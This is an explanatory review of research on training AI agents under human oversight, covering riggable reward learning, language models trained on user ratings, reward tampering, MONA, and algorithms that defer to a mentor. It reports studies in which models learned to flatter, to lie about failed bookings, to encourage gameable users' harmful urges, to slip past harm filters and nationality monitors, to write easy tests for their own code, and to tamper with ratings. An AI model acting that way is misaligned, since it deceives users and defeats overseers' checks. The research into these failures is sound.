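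REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, makes the comparison less certain because it matched none of the other approaches when Langlois and Everitt tried it on a slot-machine problem. The arms pay 1, 0 and −1, and the override favours whichever arms the policy is least likely to choose. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst arm and averaged a reward of 0.55. The three table-based rules always chose the best arm and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE divided its choices between the two better arms and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave its behaviour for future work, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

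Whether a learning rule responds to being overridden probably depends on which action gets the credit. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training in which a fixed policy sometimes takes over. The agent's own policy learns nothing from the steps the fixed policy controls, so the agent can remain unreliable in the situations where it most needs help. Steps before a takeover can still gain or lose credit for what follows, which would make this kind of training closer to Empirical Sarsa. Language-model training usually credits the text the model itself wrote and treats a blocked command as the environment's reply, which makes direct reward maximization the better comparison.

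Çağatan and Zhao also gave the Off-Switch grid to language models that hadn't been trained on it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the safety measure, close to the 42 points for walking straight through. The model's reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an object to collect, and after being shut down it concluded that it must have picked the object up. Its score therefore doesn't show that it was indifferent to being switched off.

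## Language models trained on users' approval

Even an agent that ignores a mentor's overrides can learn to change what the mentor says if the mentor's answers determine the agent's reward. A chatbot trained on users' ratings, for example, can learn to flatter users or lie to them about a booking that failed.

### Choosing which parent to ask

An agent can change an answer by choosing who gives it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function by asking while they are already trying to maximize it. In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1, whichever parent the child asks. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who maximizes reward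 asks the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. Let $h_m$ be the record of what the agent has done and seen so far, $h_n$ the complete record at the end, and $P(R \mid h_n)$ the probability that the process then gives to reward function $R$. The process is unriggable if the average reward function it will arrive at,

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n)\,R$$

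is the same for every policy $\pi$, from every $h_m$. With these parents it isn't, because asking the mother always leads to the banker's function and asking the father always leads to the doctor's. If the parents are sure to agree and the child just doesn't know on what, neither choice changes the outcome. The process then has a stronger property, which Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable: the reward function depends only on facts about the world, and asking reveals them.

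Rigging can make an agent accept a pointless loss. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than 1. But if both choices were scored by the same reward function, whichever one it was, the child would have done 1 point better by asking the father.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents on a small grid. From the starting square, money lies one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The agent loses 0.1 points per step. Taking the money earns 10 points under the banker's function, and taking the stethoscope earns 1 point under the doctor's. The mother's answer counts as correct, but the agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. If it asks nobody, it averages the two functions.

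| What the parents would say | What the agent learns to do | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the mother's answer | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

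In the first case, the agent asks a needless question. The mother is certain to answer "banker", but the agent can't count the money at its full value until she has said so. In the second case, the agent avoids a useful question, because the money is worth an average of 5 points until somebody answers and nothing afterwards. The agent would therefore have a reason not to ask even if asking carried no penalty.

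An agent can sometimes manipulate even an unriggable process. Imagine that a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and that the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but an agent that swaps them is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

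Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on the answer the mentor would have given if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. They compare this to a reward function written in an envelope. An agent that must maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the note itself, but doing so gains it nothing if it must maximize what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. On the grid, the default was to walk to the mother, and agents trained this way reached the best possible scores in the table. But the designer has to define "asking" and "the mother" precisely in advance. If people can revise the reward while the agent is running, the agent will almost certainly be able to rig the process.

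### Training on simulated ratings

A chatbot can adapt its replies to the person who will rate it, though it usually can't choose that person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when training rewards high ratings, using four settings with about 128,000 opening situations.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
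|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user describes a harmful urge, such as theft or drug use | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the dangers, so that more users try it |
| Politics | A question reveals the user's opinions | Agree strongly, however extreme they are |

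The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round it talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated each reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely, and began the next round with the updated model. KTO suits this data because it doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message.

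Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model could discover it only by chance. Three sizes of another model, Gemma 2, developed the same problems.

In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. That is plausible for a failed booking, where no user can see the error, but less so for therapy, where many people would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed "gameable" users, who gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, with users who didn't. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' urges and treat everyone else properly.

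A small example shows why training favours this. Suppose that a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone the harmful reply changes the average rating by

$$0.02 \times 3 - 0.98 \times 5 = -4.84$$

while giving it only to the gameable users changes it by $+0.06$. The gain is tiny, but no other policy scores higher. If the model can't be sure who is gameable, the harmful reply raises the expected rating once the chance is above $5/8$, or 62.5%.

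At first, the model could read notes that described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It learned to target them even faster when the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful. In another version, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the opening information was identical, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

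### What standard tests missed

Several standard tests barely detected the change. One compares the model's answers to quiz questions with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is Paris" to measure how far the hint sways the model. Another checks whether the model praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it, and a third checks for toxic language. Training often left the scores unchanged even when all users were gameable. In the therapy setting with 2% gameable users, the trained model scored the same as the original.

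Models also behaved harmfully on topics they hadn't trained on, and one trained only in the advice setting also lied about bookings. The tests probably missed this behaviour because they didn't include the situations that triggered it. A developer could find the problem by inspecting conversations like those used in training, but an outside tester without access to them might not.

Written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning of harmful behavior either. Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model write out its reasons before replying, though they hadn't trained it on written reasoning. It nearly always described harmful encouragement as good for the user.

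They also tried two safeguards during training, the first of which was to mix in standard safety examples. Even when these made up to 75% of the data, the therapy model remained nearly as harmful. It scored better on the standard tests, so the safeguard mainly hid the problem.

The second was a filter in which GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and discarded those it judged harmful before the model learned from them. Williams and colleagues tried giving the filter a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the discarded conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting.

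In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had access to the tool's error messages, and its instructions stated that hiding an error was deception, but it still let many of these conversations through. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model learned from the remaining borderline ones to encourage harmful urges.

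### How far the simulation carries over to people

The simulated users followed instructions about what to like, and some of the settings were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took harmful advice had a good time and gave higher ratings afterwards. The study therefore doesn't show how often this would happen with real users, but it does show that training can teach a model to target a small group who reward harmful replies, provided the model can recognize them. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those models had no information about individual evaluators, so they couldn't target any of them.

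A related problem affected real users in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, whose training added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. The updated model was more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after launch.

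The warning signs resembled those in the simulation. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users who tried the update early liked it. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It is therefore unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

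An experiment at Meta better isolates the effect of ratings. Users of the company's chatbot can put a heart on a message, and do so for about one message in 1,000. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to predict these hearts and used its predictions to train a chatbot. It also rewarded the chatbot for helpfulness and safety, with weights fixed at 0.7 and 0.3, and varied only the weight on hearts.

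In live tests with at least a million prompts for each version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The predictor also tended to score justified refusals lower, because users rarely react warmly to them. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and when hearts had too much weight, the chatbot began ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" Such sign-offs are far milder than encouraging drug use, but they also raise the rating without improving the help.

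Real users sometimes reward conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude. Conversations that had the potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting their beliefs or actions, received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Among conversations where the distortion appeared to have happened, approval was well below average when it affected the user's value judgements or actions, but above average when it affected their beliefs about reality. One explanation is that users who come to believe something false don't realize it, whereas they can regret a bad decision.

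Ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy, and may not be the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined several fully open models at every saved stage of training. It traces sycophancy mainly to pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and to supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, both of which come before training on people's preferences. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), earlier evidence was mixed, since one study found sycophancy in pretrained models and another couldn't reproduce this with OpenAI's models. A developer who stops using ratings may therefore still have a flattering chatbot. But sycophancy that begins before training on ratings can't explain why Meta's chatbot changed with the weight given to hearts, or why Llama began to lie about bookings only after training on ratings.

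### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes decoupled approval, in which the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the mentor to rate the other by how well it would turn out in the long run. Training uses that rating alone, with no credit for anything that happens later.

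Suppose an assistant can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the mentor's next rating. It currently does each half the time.

| | Average recorded rating for working | Average recorded rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor rates the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Mentor rates a separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

In the first row, tampering raises its own rating, so training reinforces it. In the second row, the assistant has tampered half the time regardless of which action the mentor is rating, so both actions' average ratings rise by 5 and working is still rated higher.

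Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. A policy-gradient method moves the policy in the direction $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$, multiplied by the rating. Since the agent draws $k$ independently of the action that produced $c$, the average contribution of tampering is

$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = 0$$

because the second factor is always zero.

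Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. The game stored each rating as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push. The table shows the share of episodes with tampering and the average return from apples.

| Training method | Tampering | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
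| Q-learning, mentor rates the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, mentor rates the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came before decoupling, when the agent learned from approval and looked only one step ahead. It had no reason to detour to the blocks, but it still moved them when it passed by. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, it reduced the tampering rate to that of an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. The tampering detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, much as Llama found subtler ways past the filter.

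The best decoupled agent earned about 7% less than the agent with the protected reward. The gap would probably be larger with a human mentor. In the experiment, a program that had learned from the true rewards supplied the ratings, and training took about 100 million steps. A person would also have to judge actions that nobody carried out by imagining their results.

The proof assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. It fails for what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise their own ratings more than those of other actions. If a chatbot puts a user in a good mood, ratings may rise for any reply, and decoupling removes the incentive to do this. But if it persuades a user that doctors exaggerate the dangers of smoking, ratings rise mainly for replies that encourage smoking. With language models, the user also has to read a reply to rate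 it, so flattery can work even in a reply that the chatbot only asks about. Decoupling would therefore do little against the therapy model's encouragement.

### Leaving later effects out of the reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the rating on the action the agent takes but give it no credit for what follows. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training makes the agent choose the action with the highest value of

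$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer, who plays the mentor's part here, makes this forecast without seeing the actual results. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. If an early step secretly makes it easier to fool the overseer later, it earns nothing extra.

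In one test, a language model earned points first for writing correct checks for a program and then for writing a program that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very easy checks and then poor code that passed them. MONA used the same two rewards but gave the check-writing step no credit for points the program earned later. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own checks but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of thorough checks.

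In another test, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The MONA model didn't do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as possible without knowing the applicant's nationality.

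The third test was a grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026) confirmed in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the published data, that ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of episodes and that MONA led to cheating in none.

MONA limits an agent's performance because the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned that move. Because of this limitation, the researchers considered the method unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and meant it for more capable ones.

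Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards, but the agent can still gain by making its current action look more useful to the overseer than it is. They say the method can't cure sycophancy within a single reply. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the therapy and politics conversations had only one reply, so MONA wouldn't change how those models behaved. It could help in the advice setting, where the model gained from ratings that users gave after acting on its advice. In the booking setting, a false confirmation earns a good rating immediately, so MONA would help only if the overseer could see the tool's error.

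One remedy for flattery is to ask people for their ratings later, when they know how things turned out. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the withdrawn update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A traveller will rate a false booking confirmation differently after arriving at the airport without a ticket. But a delayed rating also rewards the model for anything it did in the meantime to change what the user believes or wants.

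Farquhar and colleagues used the loan test to show that cheating can return when approval is based on results. They passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the score of the copy's decision as the approval, instead of forecasting how useful the summary would be. The model again learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the copy responded to it. For this reason, they recommend basing approval on forecasts. They recommend other methods against flattery within a single reply.

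Forecasting takes an overseer a lot of time, so developers would probably train a program to do it. Heath tried this on the camera grid. With the best learned overseer, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% when the approval was exact. In most of the others it did nothing useful, probably because it had only 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments ran for about a million. With that much training, the agent might complete the task, or it might find the learned overseer's mistakes.

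## Agents that reason about the mentor and defer by rule

Training an agent on its overseer's approval gives it a reason to please or mislead the overseer. In several mostly theoretical proposals, the agent instead estimates what the mentor would do, or how well earlier answers cover the present situation. A rule set in advance, which training can't change, uses this estimate to decide whether the agent asks for help. The agent isn't penalized for asking. The proposals differ in what triggers a query and in what they assume about the agent's effect on the mentor.

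### Traps and a mentor who avoids them

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts with a problem that an agent can't solve alone. In one world, the agent earns 1 point per step as long as it chooses action A. If it ever chooses B, it enters what Kosoy calls a trap, a state where it earns nothing forever. In a second world, A and B are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so every learning method fails badly in at least one of them.

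A mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, solves this problem. At any step, the agent can let the mentor act in its place and then see the action and its result. The mentor must be "sane", which means that in every state they avoid actions that lead into a trap. They must also have more than some small probability $\epsilon$, in every state, of taking an action that is best in the long run. In the example, one query is enough. If the mentor chooses A, the agent can rule out the world where A is the trap, because a sane mentor would never choose A in that world.

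In general, the agent starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses. Each describes both how the world responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. The agent then works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, it draws one hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action. If so, it acts. Otherwise it asks.
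3. After each step, it updates the probabilities and drops any hypothesis that has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

Dropping unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take small risks instead of asking about every remote possibility. But it may also drop the true hypothesis, with a probability of at most $\eta(N-1)$. With $N = 100$ hypotheses and $\eta = 0.0001$, this bound is just under 1%.

The number of queries stays limited because the agent asks only when its hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so each answer tells it something. Its initial uncertainty is $\ln N$, and each query removes, on average, at least an amount proportional to $\eta\epsilon$. The expected number of queries is therefore at most proportional to

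$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\epsilon}$$

Making the threshold ten times smaller lowers the limit on the agent's chance of dropping the true hypothesis by a factor of ten, but raises the limit on the number of queries by the same factor.

If the designer chooses settings to suit the discount factor $\gamma$, the upper bound on the agent's average loss per step shrinks like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and the upper bound on queries grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For an agent that looks 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on average loss is a tenth as large and the bound on queries is ten times as large. The agent can also do much better than its mentor. In an environment without traps, even a mentor who acts at random can count as sane, and the agent learns the best policy from its rewards.

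### Preparing for the worst plausible world

Kosoy's proof covers only a finite number of states and hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, remove both restrictions. Their agent can consider infinitely many world-models, including ones where the effect of an action depends on everything that has happened so far.

The agent assigns a probability to each possible world and updates these probabilities after every step. It also assigns a probability to each policy the mentor might have, but updates those only after steps that the mentor chose.

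To choose its own actions, the agent ranks the world-models by probability and keeps just enough of them to cover a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It then picks the policy whose worst expected return among these models is highest:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models the agent kept, and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$, scaled between 0 and 1. Suppose a delivery robot has three world-models and two routes.

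| World-model | Probability | Return on the usual route | Return on a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.59 | 0.82 |

An agent that maximizes the average takes the new route. At $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models, whose probabilities add up to 0.96. The worst case under those models is 0.5 for the usual route and 0.1 for the new one, so the agent takes the usual route. At $\beta = 0.85$, it would keep only the first model and take the new route.

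The agent decides whether to ask by comparing the mentor with this worst case. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the return $X$ that this mentor would earn in that world. Let $Y$ be the agent's own worst-case return and $Z$ a random positive margin, for example any number between 0 and 2 with equal probability. The agent defers to the mentor if

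$$X > Y + Z$$

If $X$ is 0.8 and $Y$ is 0.5, the agent asks when $Z$ is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. If $Y$ rises to 0.75, it asks 2.5% of the time. It also asks whenever $Y$ is zero, because it then can't rule out losing everything, whichever action it takes.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if nobody told it the event was bad. An event here is anything that a program with set limits on time and memory could recognize from the agent's record and next action.

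The proof constructs a second model that behaves identically to the true one until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Observations before the event can't distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always includes the second model when it computes a policy's worst-case return, and any policy that immediately causes the event has a worst-case return of zero. The agent therefore does something else or, if every policy scores zero, asks the mentor.

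Let $w(\mu)$ be the starting probability of the true world-model and $c_E$ the twin's starting probability as a fraction of it. The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

With $w(\mu) = 0.1$ and $c_E = 0.01$, keeping the risk below 1% over the agent's lifetime requires a $\beta$ above 99.999%. $\beta$ can be lower if the mentor acts alone at first, because the agent then assigns the true model a higher probability by the time it starts acting.

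This guarantee covers only the first occurrence of the event. Once the mentor has caused the event and rewards have continued, the evidence rules out the twin, and the agent may repeat the event. For example, if an instructor drives over a level crossing without looking and nothing happens, the agent may later do the same.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the probability of a query falls to zero over time, and that the agent's policy eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor's would from the same point on. They give no rate for either, so a designer can't use the proof to estimate how many queries to expect. The agent can outperform its mentor. If heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, and the mentor decides by flipping a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

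Mentee, a related agent from Cohen and colleagues, is more likely to ask for help the more it expects the mentor's actions to change its beliefs about the world and the mentor. Its query rate also falls to zero. But when it acts alone, it maximizes the average return, so it lacks the pessimistic agent's protection against unprecedented events.

In these designs, the mentor acts instead of approving the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter argue that this matters because a person may not recognize that a complicated sequence of actions would end in disaster, but is very unlikely to carry out that sequence themselves.

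### Asking when no earlier answer is close enough

Keeping track of probabilities over possible worlds quickly becomes unmanageable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use the similarity between situations instead. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action there. They assume that the mentor's answer for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

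$$\big|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

They call this local generalization. The constant $L$ limits how fast an answer becomes unreliable with distance.

Suppose an agent driving a car must decide whether to brake or continue, and a single number between 0 and 1 describes the gap to the car ahead. The mentor has already said "brake" at 0.10 and 0.30 and "continue" at 0.80. At each step, a default program proposes an action, and the agent looks for the nearest earlier answer that recommended the same action. It may reuse that answer if it is at most 0.05 away. If $L$ is 0.02, a reused answer adds at most $0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001$ to the chance of catastrophe.

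| Gap | Proposed action | Nearest answer with that action | Distance | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Brake | 0.30 | 0.03 | Brakes |
| 0.45 | Continue | 0.80 | 0.35 | Asks; the mentor says "continue" |
| 0.47 | Continue | 0.45 | 0.02 | Continues |
| 0.33 | Continue | 0.45 | 0.12 | Asks; the mentor says "brake" |

In the last row, the agent asks even though it has an answer from only 0.03 away, because that answer was "brake" and the default program would continue.

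At most 20 answers of each kind fit between 0 and 1 if they are all more than 0.05 apart, so the distance rule can trigger at most 40 queries in which the mentor agrees with the proposed action. In the rule's other queries, the mentor corrects the default program, so their number depends on how fast that program learns. The program weights many candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. To keep learning, it also occasionally queries the mentor at random.

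Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues divide the line into many narrow sections, each with its own right action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in the next. As the number of steps grows, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of them becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn, such as policies with a single cut-off between braking and continuing. For that class, they need some randomness in which situations come up.

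Under these assumptions, the agent's total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero as the planned number of steps $T$ grows. The share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor also goes to zero.

An agent can avoid catastrophe without doing its job, and the 2024 paper left open whether it could do both. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that it can. They measure regret against a mentor who starts in the same place as the agent but then chooses their own actions. If the agent falls into a trap on the first step and the mentor doesn't, the agent's regret can be almost $T$ points. Cohen and Hutter instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap could still match the mentor.

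If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, regret and queries both grow at most roughly in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The exponent is below 1, so both grow more slowly than time. For $n=1$, the exponent is 3/4. Leaving out constants, the agent needs about 1,000 queries in 10,000 steps, or 10%, and about a million in 100 million steps, or 1%. With ten numbers per situation, it needs about 530,000 queries in a million steps, and it takes about $10^{22}$ steps for the query rate to fall to 10%. Plaut and colleagues consider the algorithm unready for practical use and suggest that some initial data could greatly reduce the number of queries.

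The method also relies on measuring exactly how unfamiliar a situation is. Nobody can yet do this reliably, as the late calls for help in CoinRun showed.

### Learning only from the answers

Frye and Feige (2019), in *Parenting*, built a working program that also asks for help in unfamiliar situations. In their small grid worlds, the agent looks at the four neighbouring cells and counts how often it has already asked for help in the same surroundings. If the count is $f$, it asks again with probability $p^f$, so it always asks the first time. After ten queries, it asks on about one in 1,000 visits if $p=0.5$, and on about 90% of visits if $p=0.99$.

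The agent offers the mentor two possible actions. The mentor can prefer one, call them equal or reject both. If the mentor rejects both, the agent proposes another pair. In familiar surroundings, the agent acts alone and sometimes records short clips, which the mentor later compares in pairs.

Training uses supervised learning, which means that the program learns to reproduce the answers it was given. The policy $\pi$ serves as a prediction of what the mentor prefers:

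$$P(\text{mentor prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s) + \pi(b \mid s)}$$

If the policy assigns probability 0.3 to $a$ and 0.1 to $b$, it predicts that the mentor will prefer $a$ 75% of the time. When the mentor does prefer $a$, training raises this figure. Training assigns no value to the query itself and doesn't reward anything the agent did before asking. If the agent happens to distract the mentor and gets an easy "yes", training strengthens the approved action but not the distraction.

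An agent trained this way only copies the mentor's judgement of single actions. To get past this, Frye and Feige show the mentor longer clips as training goes on, a process they call maturation. Suppose the mentor can see only one move ahead in chess. The agent first learns the moves this mentor prefers. It then shows the mentor clips of two moves, where a new policy picks the first move and the old policy picks the second. The mentor can now recognize a good first move by the position it leads to, without understanding the strategy.

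Longer clips probably restore some of the incentive that supervised learning removes. If an early action makes the rest of a clip look better than it is, the mentor may prefer that clip, and training then reinforces the early action. MONA avoids this by having the overseer judge each step without seeing its results.

The experiments couldn't show such an effect, because a program with exact knowledge of the task played the mentor. *Parenting autonomous agents for AI Safety*, an account from Faculty, the company where both researchers worked, describes one of the tests. An agent has to water dry plants, but if it steps into a bucket, every plant looks healthy to it. An agent rewarded for the number of healthy plants it sees heads for the bucket. The parented agent doesn't, because the mentor never prefers that action. This works because the bucket doesn't affect the mentor's view of the garden.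 If the mentor also saw only healthy plants, they might well choose the bucket.

### When the agent changes the mentor

All these proposals take the mentor's way of answering as given.

| Proposal | What decides a query | What it assumes about the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | At least one remaining hypothesis rules out that the mentor would take the action | Avoids traps in every state, with a policy that depends only on the state |
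| Pessimistic agent | The mentor's estimated return exceeds the agent's worst case by a random margin | Follows one policy, which may depend on the whole history |
| Plaut and colleagues | No earlier answer with the same action is close enough | Follows a policy fixed at the start, whose answers carry over to similar situations |
| Parenting | The agent has rarely asked in the same surroundings | Compares actions accurately and consistently |

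A real instructor's behavior changes with what the learner does. Suppose weeks of smooth driving have relaxed the instructor, who absent-mindedly says "continue" at a gap of 0.20. The agent in the one-dimensional example stores this answer. It then continues without asking at any gap between 0.15 and 0.25 whenever the default program proposes continuing. The proof no longer applies, because the instructor's answer depends on more than the gap.

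The designer could add the instructor's alertness as a second number. This raises the exponent from 3/4 to 5/6, so the agent needs about 2,150 queries over 10,000 steps instead of 1,000. But the agent would have to measure alertness, and the instructor has many other moods and beliefs that could affect an answer.

The pessimistic agent's theory allows for a mentor who changes, since the mentor's policy may depend on everything that has happened. Its theorems still hold for such a mentor but offer less protection. The guarantee about unprecedented events excludes actions the mentor chooses, so it doesn't cover a disaster the mentor causes after the agent has misled them. The guarantee about performance compares the agent with the mentor's current policy, even if the agent has made that policy worse.

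A sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid causing unprecedented events, and misleading the mentor can be one. This may protect against drastic steps such as drugging the mentor. It helps less against ordinary influence, because the agent affects the mentor a little from the first lesson and so almost immediately has precedents for doing so.

The fixed rules remove one reason to influence the mentor. When the pessimistic agent and Kosoy's agent plan ahead, they calculate returns as if they would take every later action themselves, so neither expects to gain from changing when it will ask or what the mentor will do. The mentor's answers don't determine the reward function either, so the agent can't manipulate it by choosing whom to ask. The agent's actions may still change the mentor as a side effect.

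If the mentor also supplies the rewards, the agent may again have an incentive to manipulate the mentor. Cohen and Hutter discuss an operator who types in the agent's reward at a keyboard. The agent's experience might fit two world-models, one where the reward is whatever number is entered and one where it is the operator's satisfaction. An agent that maximizes its average reward across the models could gain from seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would expect little reward from this, because seizing the keyboard wouldn't satisfy the operator. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal and don't claim that it settles the matter.

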